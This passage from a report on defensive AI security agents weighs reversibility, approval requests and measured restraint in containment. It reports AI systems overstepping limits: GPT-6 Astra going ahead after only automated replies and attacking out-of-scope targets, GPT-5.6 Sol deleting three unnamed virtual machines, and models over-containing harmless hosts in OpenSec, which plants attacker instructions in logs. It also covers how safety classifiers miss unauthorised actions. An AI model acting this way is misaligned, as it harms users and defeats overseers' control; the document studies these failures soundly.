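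Killing a process destroys whatever it held in memory, which may include the attacker's commands or an encryption key that could have unlocked the victim's files. An agent can copy the memory first, but the malicious program keeps running during the copying.

Defenders who wipe a disk need a backup from before the intrusion. In the Irish attack, a backup from any of the eight weeks before the encryption might have restored the attackers' access along with the data. Restoring a backup can also bring back old credentials. *ACRFence* (2026) cites a report of single-use tokens reappearing after someone restored a snapshot of HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores passwords and keys. If a token that defenders had revoked came back this way, the recovery would let the intruder back in.

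### Five classes and 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi turned these distinctions into five classes and applied them to 536 tools on 20 servers. Language-model agents use these tools to work with files, databases, browsers and other software. They are general office and programming tools, not security products.

| Class | Can someone recover the earlier state? | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
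| R0 | Nothing has changed | Act alone | 333 |
| R1 | Yes, exactly | Act, then notify someone | 31 |
| R2 | No, but a known step reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance | 18 |
| R3 | Only with a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4 | No | Never act alone | 115 |

These labels are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI assistance. To check them, Sufi rated a sample of 148 tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. Only 75 of the ratings (51%) matched the registry, and 67 of the other 73 were higher, meaning harder to undo. The sample included all 31 tools labelled exactly restorable in the registry, but Sufi gave only two tools that rating. Some of the disagreement was about whether to count people who might have seen a change before it was reversed. Agreement may be higher across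 the whole registry, because the sample deliberately over-represented the difficult middle classes. Still, even a co-author with AI help, who is not an independent judge, disagreed with about half the labels, which suggests that a tool's name and description are often not enough to tell whether its effects are reversible.

The scheme is too coarse for a defensive agent. Changes to access, credentials or availability all fall into R3, so almost every containment action does too. An agent following the suggested policy would have to ask before isolating a spare laptop, just as it would for the ward server, unless the hospital had documented an exception.

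Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether the classes would reduce interruptions. They took 2,158 recorded runs of agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from two public benchmarks, and worked out where different policies would have paused for approval. Their guard used the reversibility classes and also tracked whether the agent had read data that a later action could leak. They compared it with a simple rule of asking before any action that changes data.

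The action that achieved the attacker's goal was identifiable in 29 successful attacks. The guard would have paused all 29 actions, and the simple rule 18. The guard would have caught the other 11 because it treated web visits as a possible way to leak data. On 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times and the simple rule 1,895 times. Reversibility classes therefore did not reduce the number of requests, which matters because people who see too many tend to approve them without reading.

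This is probably because few actions qualify as exactly restorable. In the registry, 172 of the 203 tools that change anything are in R2 or above, where the guard requests approval by default, so this policy is nearly the same as requesting approval for every change. Saving a copy of each eligible file beforehand removed only one request from the harmless runs.

### How undoing a mistake can erase later work

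Restoring an earlier state exactly can itself do damage. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file, and a second writer then changed a different paragraph. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

- Restoring the saved copy of the whole file brought back the original text and erased the second writer's work.
- Restoring the copy only if nobody had touched the file since meant that nothing happened, so the later work survived but so did the agent's mistake.
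- A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, removed the agent's edit and kept the later one.

The results were the same for all four test files. When both edits affected the same line, the merge also stopped and left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

In a more worrying database test, an agent created a table, someone else added a row to it, and the undo step deleted the table along with the new row. The database then matched its original state exactly, so a check that only compared the final state with the original would have counted this as a complete recovery.

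If an agent wrongly rebuilds the ward server at two o'clock from its noon backup, the server will work again but will lack the prescriptions and test results entered since noon. If staff discover a mistaken change days later, restoring the old state would erase days of work. Agents and staff therefore need to find mistakes early, and an undo procedure should be able to remove only the agent's change.

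### Building reversibility in

Designers can make some destructive actions reversible by saving the current state first. An agent can move a suspicious file to protected storage instead of deleting it, or copy a disk before wiping it. This protects data, but it does not help people who need a service while it is down.

The equivalent for isolation is a time limit. Defender's automatic isolation has one, and staff can end the isolation early, but Microsoft so far offers it only for workstations. A stricter design would end the isolation unless the agent or a person renewed it with a fresh reason. The period could be fifteen minutes for a ward server and a day for a laptop. A mistaken isolation would end even if everyone forgot about it, but a real intruder would also regain access if nobody renewed the isolation. The timer should run on the isolated machine so that it still works when the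 machine can't reach the management service.

Starting with a narrow action leaves less damage to undo. The security company Trend Micro recommends excluding critical machines from some response actions, and lets administrators allow chosen traffic to an isolated server. A hospital could use the allowed-traffic setting to keep the ward server connected to bedside terminals and the pharmacy while blocking all other traffic.

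*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) combines breadth and reversibility in one score for agents that repair software services:

score = 1 − (B / B_max) × (1 − r)

Here B is how much of the system the action affects, B_max is the largest B among the actions being considered, and r is how easily someone can undo that type of action. The paper uses 30 labelled recoveries to set r at 0.90 for rolling back a configuration, 0.45 for limiting traffic and 0.10 for a restart. The agent acts alone if the score is high enough. Dividing by B_max is a mistake, because it makes an action look safer whenever a broader one is being considered. A restart that affects five services scores 0.10 if it is the broadest option, but 0.91 if the agent also considers an action that affects fifty.

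Undo stacks have the best experimental support. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan et al., 2025) describes a group of language-model agents that repair failing cloud services. Before each attempt, the system records the current state and calculates a severity score from alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity. It then runs up to 20 commands and records the changes on an undo stack. If the score is worse afterwards, an undo agent reverses the changes, starting with the latest. The system blocks any command it can't undo, or replaces it with one it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

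With GPT-4o, this system solved 9 of 13 repair problems. A version that could retry but not undo its failed attempts solved 3, and a version with only one attempt solved 2. The sample is small, but the difference is large, and failed repairs that were not undone plausibly left the services harder to fix.

Chen and colleagues prove that an attempt never leaves severity above its starting level, provided that undo is exact and nothing else changes the system during the attempt. Neither condition is safe to assume during an attack. The intruder and the clinicians are also changing the network, and a rollback could erase the clinicians' work.

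When an agent cannot exactly undo an action, it can use compensating steps. *SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts a database method called a saga, which gives each step of a long job its own compensating step. If the fourth step fails, the system compensates for the third, second and first, in that order. It also records which steps depend on others. The reverse order matters in network defence because an agent that has moved a service to a new server and then isolated the old one must reconnect the old server before moving the service back.

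Chang and Geng tried the design on four planning problems, such as getting guests to a wedding despite traffic, but reported no success rates. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that the design relies on a language model to find the compensating step, and the model may hallucinate one. Defensive agents can largely avoid this because they use few types of action. For example, a Defender connector from the login software company Ping Identity already pairs isolating a device with releasing it, and restricting applications with removing the restriction.

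An agent can also check whether an action can be undone before taking it. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) uses a hand-written table of which actions reverse or compensate for which others. The program searches the table for a sequence that would undo the proposed action. It gives the sequence the score of its lowest-scoring step, so one irreversible step brings the score to zero. The program blocks any action that scores below 0.8.

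They tested it with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores improved in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. In the shop, the program often blocked returns and exchanges, which can be what a customer wants. A version given so little of the table that it blocked almost every change raised one model's airline score by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080. The gains may therefore have come from blocking actions in general rather than from judging reversibility well.

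Earlier researchers tried to make agents learn from experience which actions can be reversed. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained a second policy to return an agent to its starting state, and stopped the agent from taking actions that this policy probably couldn't reverse. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to tell which of two observations came first. If the order is obvious, as with a whole vase and a broken one, the change is probably irreversible. When the designer already has a model of the world, relative reachability can measure the options an action removes. None of these methods would detect a missed treatment unless the simulation or the observations included patients.

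An undo procedure can also go wrong when the agent doesn't know whether its action worked. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models on office tasks, then repeated the tasks with a fault in which an action succeeded but the confirmation never arrived. The models completed 84% of tasks without the fault, but with it they recovered in only 47% of the cases they could otherwise complete. Simply retrying duplicated an action in 53% of trials. Isolating a host twice does no harm, but resetting a doctor's password twice cancels the new password she has just received. The models recovered every time on the three tasks where the server could recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

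*Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works on persistent agents that it reviewed. A written rollback procedure may fail when staff need it, so *SecODD* would require regular rehearsals and would suspend the agent's authority to act if a rehearsal failed or took too long. Vallabhaneni and colleagues require the agent to write a rollback script for every action it proposes, but a script cannot restore lost data if there is no copy.

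### Why reversible actions need less evidence

The case for reversible action comes from economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a piece of wild land. The owner can wait and develop it later, but can't restore the wilderness after developing it. If the owner expects to learn more about what the land is worth, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, called option value. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, make a related point about language-model agents. If an agent has done something irreversible that conflicts with a new instruction, it can't follow that instruction fully, however well it plans.

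The ward server shows how much this can matter. The earlier calculation, with a fifteen-minute investigation and c = 20, charged the full 60 units for isolating the server, even after a false alarm. But if staff reconnect the server as soon as they know the alarm is false, the ward suffers only the damage from the first fifteen minutes. Call this d. Isolating now costs d if the alarm is false and 60 if it is real. Waiting costs nothing if the alarm is false and 60 + c if it is real. Isolating now is therefore better when

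p > d / (d + c)

If d is 10, the threshold falls from 75% to 33%. At that level, two out of three isolations would be mistakes. This could be hard to explain to the ward, but each mistaken isolation would be short.

Waiting is cautious only if the attack's effects can be undone, and often they can't. Defenders can't take back stolen records, and they can restore encrypted files only with a key or a clean backup. A policy that requires approval only for irreversible actions can therefore allow permanent harm in order to avoid a lesser harm. If the attacker could copy enough records in fifteen minutes to raise c to 40, the threshold for isolating the ward server would fall to 20%.

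The argument for reversible action is weak when most of the harm comes early. If 50 of the 60 units of harm occur in the first fifteen minutes, perhaps because a patient is in surgery, the threshold is 71%. The argument fails completely if nobody investigates or the machine gets stuck in isolation, because a false alarm then causes the ward all 60 units of harm and the threshold returns to 75%. An agent shouldn't count an action as reversible at 3 a.m. if the only person who can reverse it starts work at 8 a.m.

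Option value also depends on learning something that could change the decision. Once investigators have confirmed that an intruder controls a machine and have copied the evidence they need, they gain little by keeping their options open. Wiping and rebuilding the machine is then usually better than leaving it isolated, even though the wipe is irreversible.

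## When should the agent ask a person, and does asking help?

An agent should ask a person when the answer could change its decision and is likely to prevent more harm than the delay causes. This is often the case for a hospital ward's server but almost never for an office laptop. Asking helps only if the person reads the request, and people who approve many requests in a row tend to stop reading them.

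### What an answer is worth

Suppose the agent puts the probability of an attack on the ward server at 50%. Isolating the server does 60 units of harm and leaving it connected does 50 on average, so an agent that can't ask should leave it connected. If someone could tell the agent immediately and with certainty whether the attack was real, it would isolate the server only during real attacks, and the average harm would fall to 30 units. Asking would therefore prevent 20 units of harm on average, and the agent should ask if the delay and the interruption would do less harm than that.

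Decision theorists call this the expected value of perfect information. Below the D/L threshold, the agent would otherwise leave the server connected, so the answer helps only if the attack is real, and it saves p(L − D) on average. Above the threshold, the agent would otherwise isolate the server, so the answer helps only if the alarm is false, and it saves (1 − p)D on average.

| Probability of an attack | Value of an answer about the ward server | Value of an answer about the laptop |
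|---|---|---|
| 9% | 3.6 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 20 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 24 | 0.40 |
| 95% | 3 | 0.05 |

An answer is worth most at the threshold, where isolating the machine and leaving it connected are equally good. For the laptop, an answer is worth at most just under 1 unit, because mistakenly isolating it does little damage. If the delay and interruption from each request amount to a loss of 5 units, the agent should ask about the ward server when the probability is between 12.5% and about 92%, and should never ask about the laptop.

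This calculation uses the agent's own estimate, so an overconfident agent will ask too rarely. If it puts the probability at 95% when 60% would be right, it will value the answer at 3 units instead of 24. People should therefore decide in advance which machines the agent must always ask about, however sure it is.

The most useful person to ask may be a nurse rather than a security analyst. Suppose that isolating the server would do 20 units of damage on a quiet night and 100 during an operation, and that the agent thinks these are equally likely. Isolating it would do 60 units of damage on average and leaving it connected would do 50, so without asking, the agent would leave it connected. If a nurse tells the agent which it is, the agent can isolate the server on a quiet night and leave it connected during an operation, which lowers the average to 35. Her answer reduces the expected damage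 by 15 units, nearly as much as learning whether the attack is real, and she can probably give it in a minute.

### What happens when the reviewer is wrong

Suppose an analyst misjudges the alert with probability e, whether or not the attack is real. Each missed attack adds a loss of 40 units and each needless isolation adds a loss of 60, so at a 50% probability of attack, the value of asking falls from 20 units to 20 − 50e. An analyst who is wrong 10% of the time leaves a gain of 15 units. One who is wrong 40% of the time leaves no gain, although she does better than chance, because her approval raises the probability of an attack only to 60%, the threshold for isolating.

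A reviewer who approves every request is worse than no reviewer, because the server then goes offline every time, for a loss of 60 units, whereas the agent alone would have left it connected, for an average loss of 50. Asking can also make the agent's guess look more reliable than it is, because the log will record that a person approved the isolation.

An approval is only evidence that an action is justified, and how strong that evidence is depends on how carefully the reviewer checked the request. An agent could reasonably seek a second opinion before acting on an approval that arrived two seconds after the request. It should accept a refusal, however quickly it came, because an agent that overrules people it considers careless is no longer under their control.

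### What to do while waiting

The earlier example allowed fifteen minutes for an investigation, during which a real attacker would do 20 units of damage if the agent did nothing. The agent could instead isolate the server first and reconnect it if the alarm proves false, which would do 10 units of damage to the ward. Or it could restrict the server to the connections that the ward and the pharmacy need. Suppose this restriction does 2 units of damage and limits the attacker to 4 units while the agent waits.

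| What the agent does | Cost if the alarm is false | Cost if the attack is real | Average at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolates the server without asking | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Leaves it connected without asking | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Leaves it connected and asks | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Isolates it, then asks | 10 | 60 | 35 |
| Restricts it, then asks | 2 | 66 | 34 |

The last two options are almost equally good here, but restriction is more robust. If a patient is in surgery and the first fifteen minutes of isolation do 50 units of damage, isolating first leads to 55 units of damage on average, which is worse than not asking at all. Restricting first leads to the same average damage as before, as long as it leaves the surgeons' connections open. The restriction should also expire, like any temporary isolation.

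A good request lets a tired person decide quickly without having to trust the agent's judgment. For the ward server it might read: "Files on the ward 4 medication server have been renamed in bulk since 02:00. No change is scheduled. The estimated chance of an attack is 50%. The server can now reach only the ward and the pharmacy. Should it be isolated completely? Ward 4 would lose access to its medication records. If nobody answers by 02:15, the restriction stays and the duty manager gets a call." The request should also link to the raw log entries, because a model can write a persuasive case for a bad decision and a reviewer who sees only the agent's summary can't check it.

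The agent should treat silence as neither approval nor refusal. In this example, fifteen minutes without an answer weakens the case for isolating the server. If the server has stayed fully connected, isolation can by then prevent at most 80 of the 100 units of loss, which raises the threshold for isolating it to 75%. Unless new evidence has arrived, the agent should renew the narrow measure for a limited period and ask someone else.

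### Do people read the requests?

The best direct evidence comes from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked its user before running most commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) compares this with auto mode, in which a second model, called a classifier, reviews the agent's actions and blocks commands it classifies as dangerous.

A research vendor gave coding work to 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. They refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have caught 89.6%.

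The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Security staff call this approval fatigue. Every unnecessary question therefore makes the answers to the necessary ones less reliable, and the 5-unit penalty for each request described above may well understate this effect.

A refusal rate this low would make asking harmful in the case of the ward server. Suppose a reviewer approves every justified isolation but refuses only 13.6% of unjustified ones. Given her approval, the probability of an attack rises from 50% to about 54%, still below the 60% threshold. If the agent isolates the server whenever she approves, the average loss is about 56 units, 6 more than if it had left the server alone.

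Figures from real use are harder to interpret. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. The high approval rate would be sensible if 97% of the commands were safe. People may read plans more carefully, though they also have more reasons to reject one, such as preferring another approach. The difference in rates modestly supports showing an analyst one containment plan instead of asking about each step.

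Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. In the post, it announces that auto mode will become the default for many customers and advertises that business users of the mode complete about 25% more code changes. A high block rate also proves little by itself, since a classifier that blocked every command would score 100%, and Anthropic does not report how often the classifier wrongly blocked commands in the experiment.

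Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) gives error rates for a previous version of the classifier. That version had a quick first stage that leaned towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecked whatever the first had blocked.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from staff sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
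| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminated needless interruptions, but it let through more dangerous actions. The 17% figure comes from only 52 real cases, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to tidy up code does not authorise the agent to overwrite the code's history. A defensive agent could make the same mistake by treating permission to isolate one laptop as permission to isolate the server it connects to. Each approval should therefore name the machine, the action and the time limit.

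Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their projects could explain some of the gap.

### How far does coding resemble incident response?

Coding and incident response both involve long runs of technical requests, most of which are routine and a few of which could do lasting damage, so fatigue probably affects analysts too. But the testers were working on somebody else's project in a test environment and had little to lose by approving requests. An analyst who takes a ward offline in her own hospital will face the consequences, and she may have information about the ward that isn't available to any classifier.

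Analysts also face harder decisions than the testers did. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, so a tester who read one only had to refuse it. An analyst must often judge ambiguous evidence, and refusing to contain a threat may let an attack continue. Claude Code's classifier can check a command against what the user asked for, but a defence agent may need to take a server offline when nobody has asked for that. In the simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, human review stopped more attacks than the agent did alone, though more slowly.

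The experiment therefore shows that a permission prompt can provide almost no protection, even when the danger is plain to anyone who reads it, but not that a classifier would judge containment better than an analyst. Anthropic itself still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, and isolating a ward server is one. A hospital could test its own reviewers by occasionally sending them an unjustified request that would have no effect if approved, and recording how often they refuse.

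### Agents that ask and then go ahead

Asking is also pointless if the agent acts without an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the model by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident, to see whether it would attack targets outside the exercise. Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user for permission for certain actions. But it sometimes (27%) went ahead after receiving only automated messages, and in some of those cases it noted in its reasoning that the messages were automated.

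Astra was attacking rather than defending in these exercises, and it often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. The institute could not tell how much this affected Astra's behaviour, so the rates may not apply to real networks. A defence agent in a hospital could still fail in the same way, by emailing the on-call analyst, receiving an out-of-office reply and isolating the server anyway.

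Clear limits appear to have helped more than the model's habit of asking. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

OpenAI separately tested a written policy on when its models should stop and get the user's approval. In office tasks designed to induce mistakes, the policy reduced the rate of unwanted outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Most of Sol's improvement came from fewer unauthorised purchases. Service disruption, the category closest to false containment, was rare with or without the policy and did not improve for either model.

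Even two failures in 500 are too many if each takes a ward offline, so the safeguard should not depend on the model's behaviour. The system that carries out isolations can block any isolation of a ward server that lacks a signed approval from a named person. An automated reply would then not authorise an isolation, even if the agent treated it as approval.

### Who may authorise what

Governments have published more advice on AI agents in general than on agents that defend networks. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), from Australia's cyber security centre and five partner agencies, advises that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when the agent needs approval. It recommends classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring a person's approval before any high-impact action. It also advises that the agent should stop and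 escalate in uncertain situations.

Stopping is sensible for an agent that pays invoices, but during an attack it leaves the intruder free, so a defensive agent needs a fallback such as the restricted connection described above. Claude Code has the same limitation, because after three blocked actions in a row it hands over to the user, or shuts down if it is running without one. ASD's ACSC also says organisations should use AI agents only for low-risk tasks, which, read strictly, would rule out automatic containment on a ward.

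Guidance for incident response is more permissive. NIST suggests automating some containment, such as quarantining malware or moving an infected computer to a separate network for repair, as long as staff can still choose and carry out actions by hand. It says people choose actions more quickly when they have written criteria. It also suggests authorising internet providers to act automatically against some attacks, such as floods of traffic meant to overwhelm a service.

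The advice is much stricter for operational technology. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (CISA, 2025), from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice. It says that in these settings language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* recommends that response plans state when and where to disconnect systems and who has the authority to do it. It also warns that badly scoped blocking can interfere with safety-critical processes.

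Hospitals fall between these two kinds of guidance because they run office computers alongside equipment that keeps people alive. The HIPAA Security Rule, which protects electronic patient records in the US, requires a procedure for accessing records in an emergency but does not specify who may disconnect the server that holds them.

Products give agents different authority over different machines. On critical machines, Microsoft Defender takes a smaller automatic action instead of asking a person. Its automatic isolation covers only workstations, and trackr.live's *Defender’s Auto-Isolate Preview* explains that servers and other critical machines get narrower automatic containment, which blocks particular ports and directions of traffic according to the machine's role. Microsoft designed this so that machines such as domain controllers, which check logins across a Windows network, keep working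 while Defender blocks the attacker.

Administrators can also exempt machines from automatic responses, but Microsoft advises against it. According to Microsoft, attackers compromised a high-value machine such as a domain controller in more than 78% of attacks directed by people. Any vendor would probably discourage customers from switching off its product, but if the figure is roughly right, exempting every critical machine would disable the automatic response on machines that most of these attacks reach. A narrow measure that the ward has already tested is usually better than an exemption.

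Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, propose writing such limits into an "autonomy envelope". This lists the actions an agent may take alone, the equipment it may never alter automatically except under emergency authority, how long each measure may last and what the agent does if its sensors fail. The agent must escalate if any one of four conditions holds:

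time > T, or confidence < τC, or risk > τR, or externality > τX

The symbols on the right are limits that operators and regulators set in advance. "Externality" means effects on other organisations. When the agent crosses a limit, it either requests authorisation or switches to a safe mode with fewer powers.

The externality condition is a useful addition, because a hospital can accept risks for itself but not for the ambulance service that shares its network. The confidence condition would produce too many requests. With a limit of 90%, the agent would have to ask about the laptop after every 9% alert, even though the answer is worth less than 1 unit. A limit based on the value of the answer would avoid this. The proposal is conceptual and sets no numerical limits, but Yazdinejad and colleagues recommend measuring how often an agent escalates needlessly and how often it fails to escalate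 when it should.

### The case for authorising actions in advance

Sometimes nobody can answer in time. Yazdinejad and colleagues give the example of an electricity substation, which a defender may have to isolate within milliseconds to stop failures from spreading. On ordinary networks, some intruders move to a second machine in under a minute. If the attack will finish before anyone reads the request, asking cannot help, and the agent must either act on rules that people approved earlier or not act at all.

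*Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (U.S. Army, 2026) describes an April 2026 meeting where the US Army and executives from 14 technology companies discussed an imagined crisis in which an enemy's AI attacked Army networks faster than people could respond. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said that defenders would fall behind if AI only assisted people, according to *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* (Axios, 2026). The Army is considering a "risk continuum" that would give agents more freedom in wartime than in peacetime.

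The exercise doesn't show that agents would use this freedom well. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes it as a seminar in which each executive offered suggestions, not a detailed simulation. The scenario assumed people would be too slow, and many of the companies sell automated defences.

Eubank also distinguished human speed from organisational speed, which weakens the case for removing people. An analyst may need two minutes to judge a request but an hour to find a manager who can approve it. Giving the on-call analyst authority to isolate a server, as CISA recommends for named staff at industrial sites, removes most of that delay without giving the agent any new powers.

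The main argument against advance authorisation is that the agent would also make mistakes at machine speed. An analyst who wrongly isolates one server will probably hear from the ward before she isolates a second, but an agent with a faulty rule could isolate forty within a minute, much as a faulty McAfee antivirus update disabled many computers in 2010. Limiting how many machines the agent may isolate before someone reviews its work would reduce this risk, though it could also leave a fast-spreading attack only partly contained.

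Authorising an action in advance is still a way of asking people, and it lets the security team consult clinicians and test which connections the ward needs without the hurry of a 2 a.m. alert. But nobody can know beforehand whether a patient will be in surgery when the alert comes. The sensible approach is to settle everything that depends on the machine in advance, so that the agent only has to ask about current circumstances during an alert.

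The agent's authority can also change with the evidence, as the Army's continuum suggests. Once staff know that an intruder has reached one host in ten, an alert has about a 92% chance of being correct, up from 9%. An analyst's answer is then worth only about 5 units, no more than is lost by asking for it, so the agent could isolate the ward server without asking her. A quick call to the ward may still be worthwhile, because the server should stay connected despite the more reliable alert if isolating it during an operation would do 100 units of damage.

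## How is restraint measured, and how restrained are current models?

Researchers measure restraint by giving an agent containment tools in a simulated attack and counting what it contains by mistake. In the most direct published test, every language model found the real threat when it acted, but most also contained something harmless. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested. Evidence from outside network defence suggests that the newer models still overreach, but less, and that their safeguards sometimes block legitimate defenders. None of these tests counts both kinds of error and weights them by the harm they cause.

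### OpenSec

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes a simulator in which each episode is one security incident. A language model plays the attacker and follows a fixed sequence: it sends a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to a second machine, accesses data and tries to send the data out. The model under test plays the defender and has 15 steps to search logs, read emails and alerts, isolate hosts, block domains, reset user accounts and submit a report. Some of what it reads contains instructions that the attacker planted.

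The simulator scores containment by what the agent does, so an agent that recommends isolating a host in its report but never isolates it gets no credit. Barnes ran 40 episodes per model, first with four models and later with eight. The table gives the results from his web account, *Frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), with the original four models first. The fourth column is the third divided by the second.

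| Model | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a false containment | False containment when the model acted | Containment actions preceded by trusted evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 57.5% | 77% | 42.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% | 39.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 62.6% |
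| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60% | 62% | 35.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45% | 86% | 26.7% |

Sonnet 4.5's low overall rate of false containment makes it look like the most restrained of the original four models, but that rate comes mostly from acting less often, not from choosing targets better. In 15 of its 40 episodes it contained nothing, and the attacker reached the last stage every time. It made a false containment in 18 of the 25 episodes where it acted, about the same rate as DeepSeek's. Kimi K2.5's overall rate is also low mostly because it acted less often. It acted in only 21 episodes and made a false containment in 18 of them.

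The models had trouble with restraint even though they could recognise an attack. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Sonnet 4.5 correctly classified 96 of 100 alerts, half of which were false. Classifying one alert is easier than deciding which of several machines and accounts to contain, and a model can get the first right and still take extra actions "to be safe".

GPT-5.2's typical mistakes were to isolate the second machine on the attacker's likely path and to block harmless billing and human-resources domains, often before it had searched the logs for them. Barnes infers that the models apply a playbook they absorbed in training, which is consistent with all eight opening with the same three investigative steps in every scenario. He recommends measuring how often an agent looks up trusted evidence about a target before containing it. This is useful, but it doesn't show whether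 the evidence justified the action. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 looked up such evidence more often than the other models and also had the highest rates of false containment.

Barnes also suggests that Sonnet 4.5's caution may come from the priority Anthropic gives to safety in its published principles. The results for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, also Anthropic models, count against this.

### How far to trust these figures

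Barnes has published two sets of figures for the original models. A version of the paper dated 3 February 2026 gives false containment rates of 97% for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, 90% for DeepSeek and 72% for Sonnet 4.5, compared with 45% for Sonnet 4.5 in the other set. The difference may come from the scenarios, since the paper describes 40 evaluation scenarios and the web account 60. Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest rate in both sets, but the 27-point gap suggests that the absolute numbers depend heavily on the design of the incidents. Chance also adds uncertainty, because with 40 episodes the 95% confidence interval around 45% runs from about 31% to 60%.

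The test settings probably matter too. According to *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's leaderboard, Barnes capped each response at 600 tokens (a few hundred words) and left reasoning at its default, so Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did no separate reasoning before they acted, while Kimi K2.5 did. A hospital would presumably turn reasoning on for an agent that can disconnect a ward.

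A false containment rate of this kind also has limits. Every OpenSec episode contains a real attack, so the test doesn't measure whether a model would leave a network alone when it isn't under attack. One wrongly blocked domain also counts as much as one wrongly isolated server. In the paper's results, the models averaged between 1.15 and 1.40 false actions per episode and never took more than three. That is bad, but milder than Barnes's description of models that trigger nearly every containment action available.

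The latest OpenSec results are from February 2026 and predate GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, so they are better evidence of how a model can fail than of how often current models fail.

### What the score favours

OpenSec's reward adds 1 point for each correct containment and subtracts 0.5 for each false one. If p is the probability that an intruder controls the target, containing it earns on average

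p − 0.5(1 − p)

which is positive whenever p is above one-third. Each step also costs 0.1 points, so if the action takes an extra step the threshold is 40%. The reward then becomes more permissive as mistakes accumulate, because the penalty stops growing at 1 point per type of action. After two false isolations a third costs only the step, and isolating another host pays at any probability above 10%.

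In the running example, the threshold is 60% for the ward server and 1% for the laptop. If a correct containment earns 1 point, the penalty for a false one would have to be 1.5 points for the ward server and about 0.01 for the laptop to match these thresholds. A single penalty of 0.5 is too low for the ward server and far too high for the laptop.

The reward does not penalise a missed attack, although the agent forgoes the point it could have earned. Barnes deliberately left this penalty out because he feared it would help models that contain everything to score well. Such models scored well anyway, and GPT-5.2 earned the most of the four, at 3.46 points per episode. Sonnet 4.5 earned the least, at 2.76, although it made fewer false containments. Barnes tested the models as released, so the reward ranks their behaviour but did not cause it. He acknowledges that a high reward is not enough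 to justify deployment.

### Overreach in newer models

The evidence on newer models comes mainly from coding, office work and hacking exercises. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5, though still rarely. In one case a user authorised it to delete three named virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it picked three others without asking, killed their running processes and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of the machines might be gone.

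A defensive agent could easily make this mistake. For example, an analyst might approve isolating a server whose inventory entry is out of date, and the agent, unable to find that server, might isolate the one with the closest name.

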